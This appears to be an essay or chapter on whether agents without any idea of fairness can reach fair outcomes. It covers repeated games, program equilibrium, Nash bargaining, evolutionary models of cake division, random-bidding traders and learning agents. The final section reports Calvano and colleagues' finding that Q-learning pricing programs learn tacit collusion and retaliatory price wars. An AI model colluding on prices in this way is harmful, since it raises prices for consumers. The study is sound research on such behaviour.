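The threat is also credible, because defecting is the best response to someone who will always defect. To play this strategy, a program only needs to track whether anyone has defected yet. It doesn't need the value of δ, although it will do badly against a clever opponent if its designer used it where δ is too low.

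If both traders know which round is the last, the argument no longer holds. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) shows that limited agents can still cooperate. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The best reply is to do the same until the last round and then defect, but this requires keeping count of the rounds. If using memory lowers a player's payoff even slightly, and players discount later payoffs, then in a long enough game the gain from defecting at the end is too small to justify keeping count. Two players using tit-for-tat are then in equilibrium, and both do better than if they had always defected.

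Repetition doesn't guarantee a fair outcome, though. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the traders alternate between rounds in which both send their books and rounds in which only Column does. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. Starting from a round in which both send, Row expects about 39 points and Column about 16, whereas each would get 30 if both always cooperated. Column would get even less by refusing to follow the pattern, so this is an equilibrium too.

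Results called *folk theorems* show how general this is. If players are patient enough, almost any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could jointly hold them to. In the swap, that minimum is 1 point a round. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, also warn that this kind of cooperation can be brittle. In one model they describe, players on a social network retaliate when they hear of a defection. As conditions gradually change, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everyone to no one.

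### Learning from past payoffs

Retaliation needs someone to choose the strategy in advance, but agents can also reach a kind of equilibrium by learning, if we allow for outside signals. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing from different roads, and a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other. The driver who sees red expects the other to go, so waiting is better. The driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so going is better. Neither gains by ignoring the light, even if nobody enforces it. In 1974 Robert Aumann called this a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that a player who learns only their own part cannot expect to gain by doing something else while the others play theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

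*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes a learning rule called *regret matching*. After each round, an agent calculates how much more it would have earned if it had taken a different action every time it took the one it just used. If the difference is positive, that is its regret. The agent then switches to the other action with a probability proportional to the average regret per round, and otherwise repeats its last action.

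Suppose an agent has played ten swaps and sent its book in four of them, including the last. In those four, its partner sent a book three times and kept it once. The agent earned 9 points from them and would have earned 16 by keeping its book. Its regret is therefore 7 points, or 0.7 per swap over all ten. Dividing 0.7 by a constant, say 14, gives a 5 per cent chance that the agent switches to keeping its book in the next swap.

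Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if everyone follows this rule, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. A player needs to know its own payoffs and what everyone did, but not the others' payoffs. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes a variant in which a player knows only its own available actions and the payoffs it has received. It needn't know its own payoff function or how many other players there are.

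In the swap, regret matching leads to defection, because an agent always regrets having sent its book and never regrets having kept it. Once it switches to defection it never switches back, so two such agents end up defecting for good. In other games, the rule doesn't always find a Nash equilibrium. It also depends on inertia, meaning that an agent always has some chance of repeating its last choice. Without inertia, if Binmore's honeymoon couple start out in different places and each always switches to wherever the other was last, they will miss each other every evening.

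The rule can fail if other players know about it, because they can choose actions that keep an agent's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give a more complicated procedure that removes regret whatever the others do, and it doesn't involve predicting anyone or judging their intentions either.

### Programs that read each other

Cooperation can be stable in a single swap if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a game in which each of two people submits a program, and the programs then play for them. Suppose both submit this one:

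*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one person submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the person who changed programs gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls it a *program equilibrium*. Each program only compares the other's text with its own, without predicting what the other will do.

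Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players and any finite game. As with the folk theorems, the outcomes need not be fair. For example, both players could submit a program that, if the texts match, makes Column send its book and Row send its own only half the time. Row then averages 4 and Column 1.5. Column would get only 1 by submitting a different program, so this is also a program equilibrium.

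Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, objects that the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If one of two otherwise identical programs contains an extra space, both defect. His replacement cooperates with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it. Each level of simulation has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain eventually ends, and every level above copies that cooperation. A player who submits *defect* instead gets 5 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, which is less than mutual cooperation would give them.

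In both cases, the people who choose the programs do the strategic reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the theory requires these people to be rational and doesn't explain how an agent could itself learn to use such a program. We can infer something about the designers' incentives when two programs cooperate in this way, but very little about what the programs understand.

### How to divide ten points

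The results so far concern stability. Nash also proposed a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He set out four conditions that a reasonable division should satisfy:

1. Changing the units or zero point of a player's payoffs doesn't change the outcome.
2. The outcome is efficient.
3. If some possible agreements become unavailable but the chosen one doesn't, it remains the choice.
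4. If the players' positions are identical, they get the same.

Nash proved that only one rule, now called the Nash bargaining solution, satisfies all four conditions. Each player has a *fallback*, the payoff they get if talks fail. The rule selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose two traders have 10 points to divide, and the first gets *x*. If their fallbacks are *a* and *b*, the rule maximises (*x* − *a*)(10 − *x* − *b*), which gives *x* = (10 + *a* − *b*)/2. If both fallbacks are 0, each trader gets 5. If the first can get 4 elsewhere and the second can get nothing, the split is 7 and 3. Each then gains 3 points over their fallback, and the product of the gains is 9. An equal split would give gains of 1 and 5, with a product of 5.

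Whether a split of 7 and 3 is fair depends on what fairness should take into account. The agreement creates only 6 points that the traders couldn't have had without it, and they share these equally. Many people would accept the split if the first trader has a fallback of 4 because of years spent finding other customers, but they might not if the other trader has no fallback because of a recent illness. Nash's rule gives the same answer in both cases because it takes the fallbacks as given.

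Threats make this problem worse. Suppose both fallbacks are 0, but the first trader can commit to an action that would lower the other's fallback to −4 if talks fail. The formula again gives 7 and 3, so a credible threat helps the first trader as much as an honest offer from another customer would. Nash later studied such threats and noted that they need some way to force people to carry them out, because doing so usually isn't in anyone's interest once talks have failed.

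Bargainers also don't need to care about fairness to reach Nash's solution. Suppose two selfish traders take turns proposing a split of the 10 points, and after each refusal talks have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, leaving both with nothing. The first to propose can keep about 5.26, because the other can't do better by refusing. As the chance of collapse shrinks, the split approaches 5 and 5. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the same argument leads to Nash's solution more generally. An equal split may therefore result from patience and bargaining power, even if neither trader treats equality as a reason.

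Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that another reasonable set of four conditions also leads to exactly one solution. It gives the players gains in proportion to the most that each could have hoped for. Suppose the fallbacks are both 0, but the second trader has no use for more than 5 points. Nash's rule still gives 5 and 5, because the equal split is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives 6.67 and 3.33, because the first trader could have hoped for 10 and the second only for 5. We can prove which division follows from each set of conditions, but we can't use mathematics to decide which set to adopt.

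### Choosing an equilibrium, and leaving one

Nash's argument about rational players works only if there is a single prediction, so it doesn't help the honeymoon couple, whose game has several equilibria. Halpern points out that players who meet only once have no way to know which equilibrium to expect.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed choosing between equilibria by *risk dominance*. In a game with two players and two strategies, this means multiplying the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is less risky. Suppose the repeated swap has a continuation probability of 0.55 and the traders consider only permanent retaliation and constant defection. Two retaliators cooperate and expect 6.67 points each, and one who switches to constant defection loses 0.44. Two constant defectors expect 2.22 each, and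 one who switches to retaliation loses 1. The products are about 0.2 and 1, so defection risk-dominates, even though cooperation is stable and gives each trader three times as many points. Cooperation becomes less risky only if the continuation probability is above 0.6.

A program can follow this rule without any idea of fairness. But the rule is only useful if the players expect each other to follow it, and theorists have proposed several other rules that give different answers in larger games. A shared history or a widely known custom would work just as well.

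Leaving a bad equilibrium is harder. With a continuation probability of 0.9, two traders who always defect expect 10 points each and would get 30 each if both switched to retaliation. A trader who switches alone gets 9, so if each trader only plays a best response to the other, neither has a reason to go first. Talking may not solve this, because a promise to cooperate is weak evidence that a trader will cooperate. Even a trader who means to go on defecting gains by persuading the other to cooperate, since the defector's expected payoff rises from 10 to 14.

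A shared belief that people ought to keep their promises could help here, by making the promise more credible and giving each trader a reason to expect the other to switch. But a trader who expects the other to switch gains by switching too, and that expectation could have other sources. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe *disarmament games*, in which players take turns giving up some of their options in a way that the other can verify. Each player does so because it induces the other to continue. This can't always get the players to a better outcome, but when it does, their incentives are enough to get them there.

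### Agents with different standards of fairness

Players who care about fairness, or whose designers do, may still fail to agree. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using a lopsided version of the honeymoon couple's problem. Two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each.

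| Standard | Its choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Largest product of payoffs (Nash) | toss a coin that both can see | 3, 1.5 on average |

Each of these standards is impartial, since none depends on which player is which. But if one company trains its agent to seek the largest total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off player, the agents go to different concerts and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*.

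They tested it by training agents with two learning methods and then pairing up agents that had not trained together. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game on a grid, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs usually cooperated. In a repeated version of the concert game and an unequal version of the grid game, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if they didn't. In the grid game, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished it.

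Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable standards and let them try another if the partner seemed to be following a different one. This greatly improved cooperation, and agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts two standards ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one of them.

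These agents had full knowledge of each other's rewards, which real negotiators rarely have, and their designers wrote the lists by hand. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent in such cases needs to be able to tell disagreement from cheating. That is more than a best response requires, but the agent doesn't have to regard any of the standards as binding. Each agent in the experiment just maximised the formula its designers had given it.

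### Payoffs that depend on intentions

In all these results, the payoffs depend only on what the players do. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, changes this. He starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. In simplified form, Row's payoff in his model is

material payoff + (Column's kindness, as Row sees it) × (Row's kindness to Column).

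A player's kindness depends on what they gave the other player compared with what they could have given. In the swap, it is +½ for sending the book and −½ for keeping it. Returning kindness for kindness, or unkindness for unkindness, therefore adds ¼ to Row's payoff, while a mismatch subtracts ¼. In a *fairness equilibrium*, each player maximises this combined payoff and everyone's beliefs are correct.

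Mutual cooperation is a fairness equilibrium only if the stakes are small enough. Suppose each point is worth *v* on the scale of the kindness terms. If Column sends its book, Row gets 3*v* + ¼ by sending its own and 5*v* − ¼ by keeping it, so sending is at least as good when *v* is no more than ¼. Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes. Rabin proves more generally that when the stakes are small, fairness equilibria are roughly the outcomes in which the players either help each other as much as they can or hurt each other as much as they can. When the stakes are large, they are roughly the Nash equilibria.

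Row's judgement of Column depends on what Column believed. Suppose Eve goes to the boxing match, which Adam prefers. She was being kind if she expected to find him there, but leaving him on his own if she expected him to be at the ballet. To know how to respond, Adam needs a belief about where Eve expected him to be.

Column's kindness also depends on what else it could have done. If Column could only send its book, its kindness is zero by definition, and Row does better to keep its own book. A player like Rabin's would therefore presumably exploit the program *cooperate* if it knew that the program had no other instruction.

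Rabin's fairness equilibrium is the only solution concept here in which payoffs depend partly on beliefs about other players' intentions. An agent without such beliefs could make the same moves, but they wouldn't be a fairness equilibrium because the agent would lack the necessary payoffs. But Rabin's players respond to kindness because doing so raises their own payoffs, so they don't need to think that anyone owes kindness to anyone else.

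## Do evolutionary models of fair behaviour explain fairness?

Rabin gives his players a preference for fairness. Evolutionary game theorists usually leave it out. They begin with a population whose members follow simple strategies, let the more successful strategies spread, and see whether fair behaviour takes over. It often does. But several philosophers, including one who built some of these models, object that this explains only why agents act fairly.

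### Strategies that spread

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the central idea in 1973, in a paper on conflict between animals. Animals don't calculate best responses, so Maynard Smith and Price asked which strategies could survive once a whole population had inherited them. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a strategy S is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy M, either

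- S earns more against S than M does, or
- S and M earn the same against S, but S earns more against M than M earns against itself.

When mutants are rare, almost everyone they meet plays S, so the first condition usually determines whether they can spread. The second condition covers mutants that do as well against S as S does against itself, and that might otherwise spread by chance. In the swap, defection is evolutionarily stable and cooperation isn't, because defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

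This definition doesn't tell us where a mixed population will end up. For that we need a rule for how strategies spread, and the most common one is *replicator dynamics*:

next share = current share × (the strategy's average payoff ÷ the population's average payoff)

In replicator dynamics, strategies that earn more than the average payoff become more common and those that earn less become rarer. In biology, the payoffs stand for offspring, but the same dynamics can also describe imitation. The economist Karl Schlag showed that they arise when each agent compares its last payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and, if the other did better, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. As in Nash's mass-action interpretation, the agents don't need to know what game they are playing.

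### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms applies evolutionary models to fairness. Two people have to divide a cake to which neither has a special claim, and each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Any two demands that exactly use up the cake form a Nash equilibrium, including 90 per cent and 10 per cent. If you care only about your expected share, imagining that you don't know which player you will be gives you no reason to prefer one of these splits, because each gives you half the cake on average. So rational choice alone doesn't explain why an equal split seems so obvious.

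Suppose agents can demand only a third (modest), a half (fair) or two thirds (greedy). They then receive these shares:

| | Partner is modest | Partner is fair | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone is fair, each agent gets 1/2. A modest mutant gets 1/3 and a greedy one gets nothing, so fair division is evolutionarily stable.

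A population that is half modest and half greedy is stable too. Modest agents always get 1/3. Greedy agents get 2/3 in half their meetings and nothing in the rest, so they also average 1/3. A few fair mutants would get 1/2 from the modest half and nothing from the greedy half, so they would average 1/4 and die out. If the greedy share rises above half, greedy agents meet fewer modest ones and average less than 1/3, which brings their share back down. The population stays in this state even though everyone would get 1/2 if they all demanded half.

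The final mix of types in a population depends on the initial mix. A fair agent earns more than a modest one only if fewer than a third of the population are greedy. If all three types start with equal shares, replicator dynamics raises the fair share to 37.5 per cent after one generation and 42.9 per cent after two, and fair agents eventually take over. If the population starts with 10 per cent fair agents and 45 per cent of each other type, the fair share falls to 8.8 per cent, then 7.7 per cent, and eventually disappears.

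In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) ran replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting populations. The players divided ten dimes instead of the cake, and each could demand any whole number of dimes.

| Final population | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1,483 |
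| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 38 |

Skyrms had earlier found fair division about 62 per cent of the time with a cake of ten slices. The figure stayed between 57 and 63 per cent in versions with larger or smaller slices. These percentages depend on treating every starting population as equally likely, and nobody knows where real human populations started.

Random experiments can move a population from an unfair mix of demands to fair division, but slowly. The economist Peyton Young proved that if agents occasionally try a demand at random, and do so rarely enough, the population spends nearly all its time at fair division in the long run. But in a population of 10,000 agents where two thirds demand 4 dimes and one third demand 6, demanding 5 pays better than demanding 4 only once less than a fifth of the population demands 6. For that to happen, 1,334 of the agents who demand 6 would have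 to try demanding 5 at the same time. Alexander and Skyrms call the explanation "less than compelling" at this point.

### Who meets whom

The results change a great deal if agents tend to meet their own kind. Suppose each agent is paired with its own kind in 20 per cent of its meetings and at random in the rest. The unfair mix is now 62.5 per cent modest and 37.5 per cent greedy, with everyone still earning 1/3. A fair mutant meets another fair agent in 20 per cent of its meetings and a modest one in 50 per cent, so it gets half the cake 70 per cent of the time. It therefore earns 0.35 on average, which is more than 1/3, so it can spread. By the same calculation, fair mutants can invade whenever more than one in six meetings are guaranteed to be with their own kind. At 20 per cent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fair division is practically certain to evolve.

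But it isn't obvious why agents would meet in this way. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, repeats an objection that D'Arms and two colleagues made in 1998. Greedy agents get nothing from each other, so if they are clever enough to recognise each other, they should avoid meeting, which would make their meetings rarer than chance.

Alexander and Skyrms show that agents with the same strategy can meet more often than they would by chance, without recognising each other. They placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each bargained with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than it had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. In all the other runs, fewer than 17 agents had started out fair.

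This happens because fair agents at the edge of a group can earn more than their greedy neighbours. Suppose the group has a straight border, with modest agents, who demand 4 dimes, and greedy agents, who demand 6, on the other side. A greedy agent on the border gets nothing from its three fair neighbours, so it earns at most 30 dimes, even if its other five neighbours are all modest. The fair agent opposite earns 35 dimes if it has two modest neighbours, 25 from its five fair neighbours and 10 from the modest ones. The greedy agent then copies it, and the border moves. When Alexander and Skyrms gave each agent eight random strangers as neighbours in every generation, fair division took over only 68 to 70 per cent of the time, so the effect comes from having fixed neighbours.

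Cooperation in the swap is harder to evolve. If agents meet at random, it dies out whenever the population contains any defectors. Cooperators outdo defectors in every possible mix only if more than half of each agent's meetings are guaranteed to be with its own kind. In the cake game, the threshold for fair mutants to break up the unfair mix is one in six. Placing agents on a grid helps cooperators only with some payoffs. Martin Nowak and Robert May found that cooperators can survive among defectors if the reward for cooperating is 1.1 and the temptation to defect is 1.2, but not if the temptation is 2.8.

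These results fit Binmore's view that fairness evolved as a way to choose among equilibria. Fair division spreads easily in the cake game because it is an equilibrium, but in the swap the same evolutionary process usually removes the fair outcome.

The biological version of the explanation is also sensitive to detail. Neil Tennant's *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* gives the three dispositions in Skyrms's game a genetic basis and gets very different results. Skyrms had described his result as "perhaps, a beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice, and later added that this claim was "meant to be modest".

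### What the agents lack

Even if fair behaviour evolved exactly as in one of these models, the agents would still lack much of what we associate with fairness. D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, complains that evolutionary theorists say very little about what morality is. He starts from the view that morality depends on sanctions, such as punishment and guilt, and argues that Skyrms's model doesn't fit this view. In that model, a greedy agent among fair ones does badly simply because it gets no cake. If that were the whole reason for being fair, D'Arms argues, guilt would be redundant, because "recognition of the lost returns should suffice."

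Explaining sharing without mentioning guilt doesn't seem to show that guilt is redundant. We can also explain why evolution favours eating without mentioning hunger, yet hunger is what makes animals eat. Guilt might similarly be what makes people share. But the cake model gives us no reason to expect guilt, since a population without it would do just as well.

Guilt does have a role in other models. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents make mistakes and can then apologise. Guilt can benefit an agent in this game by making its apologies more trustworthy. O'Connor (2016), in *The Evolution of Guilt*, argues more generally that guilt can benefit individuals both before and after they behave badly. D'Arms's complaint is therefore stronger against Skyrms's model than against evolutionary models as a whole.

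Philip Kitcher objected in 1999 that the models omit a "superstructure" of normative concepts. People ask for half the cake and also think badly of someone who asks for more. In Skyrms's model, an agent's strategy is a single number, the share it asks for, and nothing in the model represents a judgment of what other agents ask for.

How serious this is depends on what we count as a norm. A population of fair dividers would probably pass the three tests that Anagnou and Salge propose. Its members behave alike, and different runs end in different divisions. Their demands also affect each other's payoffs, and if every agent received whatever it demanded, greedy demands would take over. But the agents don't have a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because they have no beliefs about what others think they ought to do.

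Ernst finds the same vagueness in what theorists call their models. Skyrms describes the cake game variously as a model of fairness, justice, cooperation, modesty and the social contract. These are different things. Two people can, for example, cooperate in doing something unjust. The label also matters because replicator dynamics would lead to the opposite conclusion about fairness if we took the swap as our model of it instead of the cake game.

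J. McKenzie Alexander, who worked with Skyrms on the grid model, makes the most sweeping objection. In *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007), he models trust, fairness and retribution on many kinds of networks, then argues that no such model can explain morality in the full sense. A modeller can label a strategy "punish", but the model contains only an agent that gives up some of its own payoff to lower someone else's. Alexander wants to know "why people really punish", and he thinks the models can show only why people act as if they do.

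*A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) illustrates the objection with an imaginary population. Every morning its members recite two rules: they will punish anyone who doesn't share evenly, even if doing so leaves them worse off, and they will stop sharing if the people around them have stopped and are doing better as a result. They remind themselves that these rules serve their own success. They behave just as we do, but without our moral motives. An evolutionary model fits them as well as it fits us, so a good fit can't show that the agents are moral. In the terms used for the three drivers, these people are incentive-tracking.

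The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether the models explain even the behaviour. A model can show how sharing could have arisen, but we already know that sharing is possible because people do it. We would need historical evidence to find out how it actually arose. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain the history of human morality, but it matters much less to whether agents with no idea of fairness can reach fair outcomes, because one working model is enough to show that they can.

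### Agents that get angry

Volkov replies that the critics never say exactly what is missing. If they specified what they mean by morality, modellers could try to include it. Volkov's own candidate is *emotionism*, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as anger and guilt. Psychologists often define an emotion by what sets it off and what it inclines people to do. For example, unfair treatment provokes anger, which inclines people to correct the offender even at some cost to themselves. Guilt follows one's own wrongdoing and inclines people to make amends. If an emotion is such a link between situations and behaviour, a model can include it.

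To show how this might work, Volkov built a toy model in which 200 agents on a network play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ordinary agents receive these payoffs and copy strategies that do well nearby. Emotional agents differ from them in two ways:

1. *Anger.* An emotional agent loses *d* points when its partner defects. If it had cooperated, it may then punish the partner, and the more vengeful it is, the more likely it is to do so. Punishing costs it a little but gives it some satisfaction, which also counts as points.
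2. *Reluctance.* An emotional agent takes up defection only if the gain is greater than *d*.

Agents often change strategy and less often change type, by comparing how well ordinary and emotional neighbours are doing.

In one setting, *d* is 1, and an agent who punishes loses 0.5 points and gains 2 points of satisfaction, while the offender loses 2. A defector who exploits an emotional agent and gets punished ends up with 4 − 2 = 2 points, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. The emotional agent gets 1 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, more than the 1 an ordinary victim gets.

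Volkov ran the model 100 times for 10,000 rounds. With these numbers, ordinary and emotional cooperators can coexist stably. With *d* at only 0.1 and the satisfaction at 1.5, emotional cooperators can coexist with emotional defectors. On Volkov's definition, some cooperators in the first population lack moral motives, and all the defectors in the second have them. This makes sense of familiar cases, such as people who feel terrible guilt when a dictatorship forces them to inform on their neighbours. We wouldn't call them amoral because of what they do.

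Volkov didn't need a simulation to show that a defector can have moral motives, because this follows from defining morality by type instead of by action. The simulation does show that such mixtures can last, at least with the numbers Volkov chose. Volkov didn't test how robust the results are, and describes the model as "woefully bad" if taken as a serious account of anger.

Still, the reply succeeds against Alexander's most general claim. Two agents in this model can make the same move for different reasons, and those reasons can affect what they do when circumstances change. If defecting becomes slightly more profitable than cooperating, an ordinary cooperator may switch while an emotional one keeps cooperating. Evolutionary models can therefore represent some of the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour.

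It is less clear that these causes amount to treating fairness as binding. An emotional agent is reluctant to defect but will do so once the gain exceeds *d*, so it looks a lot like an incentive-tracking agent with unusual incentives. It gets angry only when it is the victim, so it would not object to seeing one neighbour cheat another. And if the points for satisfaction also help to decide which type spreads, as Volkov's description suggests, then the model partly assumes what it should explain. If we count only the game and the points lost by punishing, the punisher in the example would have 0.5 points and an ordinary victim would have 1.

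Volkov concedes that no model can contain what anger feels like, but replies that the puzzle for evolution is why emotions motivate people to act against their own interests. Volkov also concedes that a psychopath could learn to imitate how an emotional agent makes decisions, but argues that as models become more complex and realistic, it becomes more natural to say that the agents are angry than that they are imitating anger. But complexity alone can't show that the agents are angry, because a skilled imitation of anger may be very complex too.

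The reply also depends on accepting emotionism, although Volkov needs only a reasonable conception of morality that a model can capture, not the correct one. Emotionism has obvious difficulties, since we can judge that something we did twenty years ago was wrong without feeling anything, and we can feel intense shame at tripping over in front of someone we like. It also sets a low standard for machines. Programmers could give a trading program both of the emotional agents' rules in a few lines of code, and it would then have part of morality as Volkov defines it, even though it had no idea that its partners owed it fair treatment.

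## Trading programs, pricing algorithms and learning agents

A trading program can do well without even Volkov's rules for anger and reluctance. Economists have built programs that bid at random and programs that learn prices by trial and error, and nobody would say either kind has an idea of fairness. If such a program meets a standard, an agent can meet that standard without an idea of fairness.

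### Bidding at random

In a double auction, buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a buyer and a seller trade as soon as their prices meet. Experimenters assign each buyer a value for the goods and each seller a cost, and the traders keep the difference between that figure and the price. The economist Vernon Smith reported in 1962 that people in such a market soon trade close to the price where supply equals demand and capture nearly all the available gains.

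In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that named prices at random. Some programs could name any price. Others had a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from bidding more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from asking less than their costs. Markets of constrained programs captured close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, but markets of unconstrained programs did not.

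To see why the constraint matters, suppose three buyers value a book at 10, 8 and 4 points, and three sellers have copies that cost them 2, 5 and 9. The traders gain the most, 11 points in total, if the buyers at 10 and 8 get the copies that cost 2 and 5. If unconstrained traders sell every copy, they gain only 6, because the copies are worth 22 points to the buyers and cost the sellers 16. The constraint prevents the worst trades, such as a sale of the 9-point copy to the 4-point buyer. It doesn't guarantee 11 points, since the 4-point buyer might still get the cheapest copy. But a random bid between 0 and 10 beats a random bid between 0 and 4 about 80 per cent of the time, so the copies tend to go to the buyers who value them most.

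Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In the simulations, buyers could not bid more than the goods were worth to them. An auctioneer can reasonably stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but this has the same effect only if no buyer has more money than the goods are worth to her, and no auctioneer could enforce that without knowing everyone's private values. They therefore argue that the constraint is a property of the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that the programs are more rational than people had believed. In 1975 Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already proved that random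 proposals lead to an efficient outcome in a wide class of economies, provided that nobody proposes a deal that would hurt them.

The critics seem to be right about where the constraint belongs. But refusing to trade at a loss is the most basic kind of self-interest, and here a programmer wrote it in. On either view, the traders need no idea of fairness to reach an efficient outcome.

The constrained programs do much worse on prices. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of their prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a grain exchange with prices this erratic, where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 ten minutes later, and another pays $736. Such a market could be almost perfectly efficient, because this kind of efficiency depends only on the total gain, regardless of who gets it. But these random traders fail the standard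 that Kant's merchant met by charging everyone the same price. A little learning fixes this: when programs estimate from past offers how likely others are to accept each price, and then choose the price with the best expected gain, the standard deviation falls to 1.74.

### Learning to keep prices high

Two competing shops can face the same problem as the traders in the swap. A shop cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the other. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation here too, if the shops compete repeatedly and care enough about future profits.

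Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover this by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible action in each situation. An action was one of 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates. After each round it updated the estimate it had just used:

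new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit, which plays the same role as the continuation probability. Suppose the old estimate is 3, the program has just earned 0.4, and its highest estimate in the new situation is 3.2. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.9, the new estimate is 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × (0.4 + 2.88), or about 3.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often over time. It represents a competitor only as a price that forms part of the situation.

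In the main version of the market, each product costs 1 to supply. The price in the one-round Nash equilibrium is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs usually settled between these prices. Across a wide range of settings, they earned on average 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit perfect collusion would bring. They earned 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

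High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might just have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues checked this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round after both had finished learning. The other program cut its price in response, and after a short price war both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it. If the forced cut was small, both programs then charged even less, which would be strange if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point.

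The programs also stopped colluding when retaliation could not work. If they had no memory of past prices, or gave no weight to future profit, their prices came close to the competitive level. They earned only 16 per cent of the extra profit with δ at 0.35, which is below the threshold of about 0.4 at which permanent retaliation could in theory sustain monopoly prices in this market. No pair of programs learned permanent retaliation. Short punishments suit agents that make mistakes much better, because under permanent retaliation one program would sooner or later have tried a low price at random, and both would then have been stuck with low prices.

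Calvano and colleagues ran the same experiment 1,000 times and got many different outcomes. In 28 per cent of runs, both programs ended up charging the same constant price. In 37 per cent, they charged different constant prices, and in the rest their prices moved in cycles. In about half the runs, each program's behaviour was a best response to the other's. The pairs had norms by Anagnou and Salge's three tests, but each program stored its norm only as a table of numbers.

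The programs had mostly learned how to deal with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired each program with a partner from a different run, the average share of the extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20. The share recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but a program with a general understanding of cooperation would presumably not have needed to start almost from scratch.

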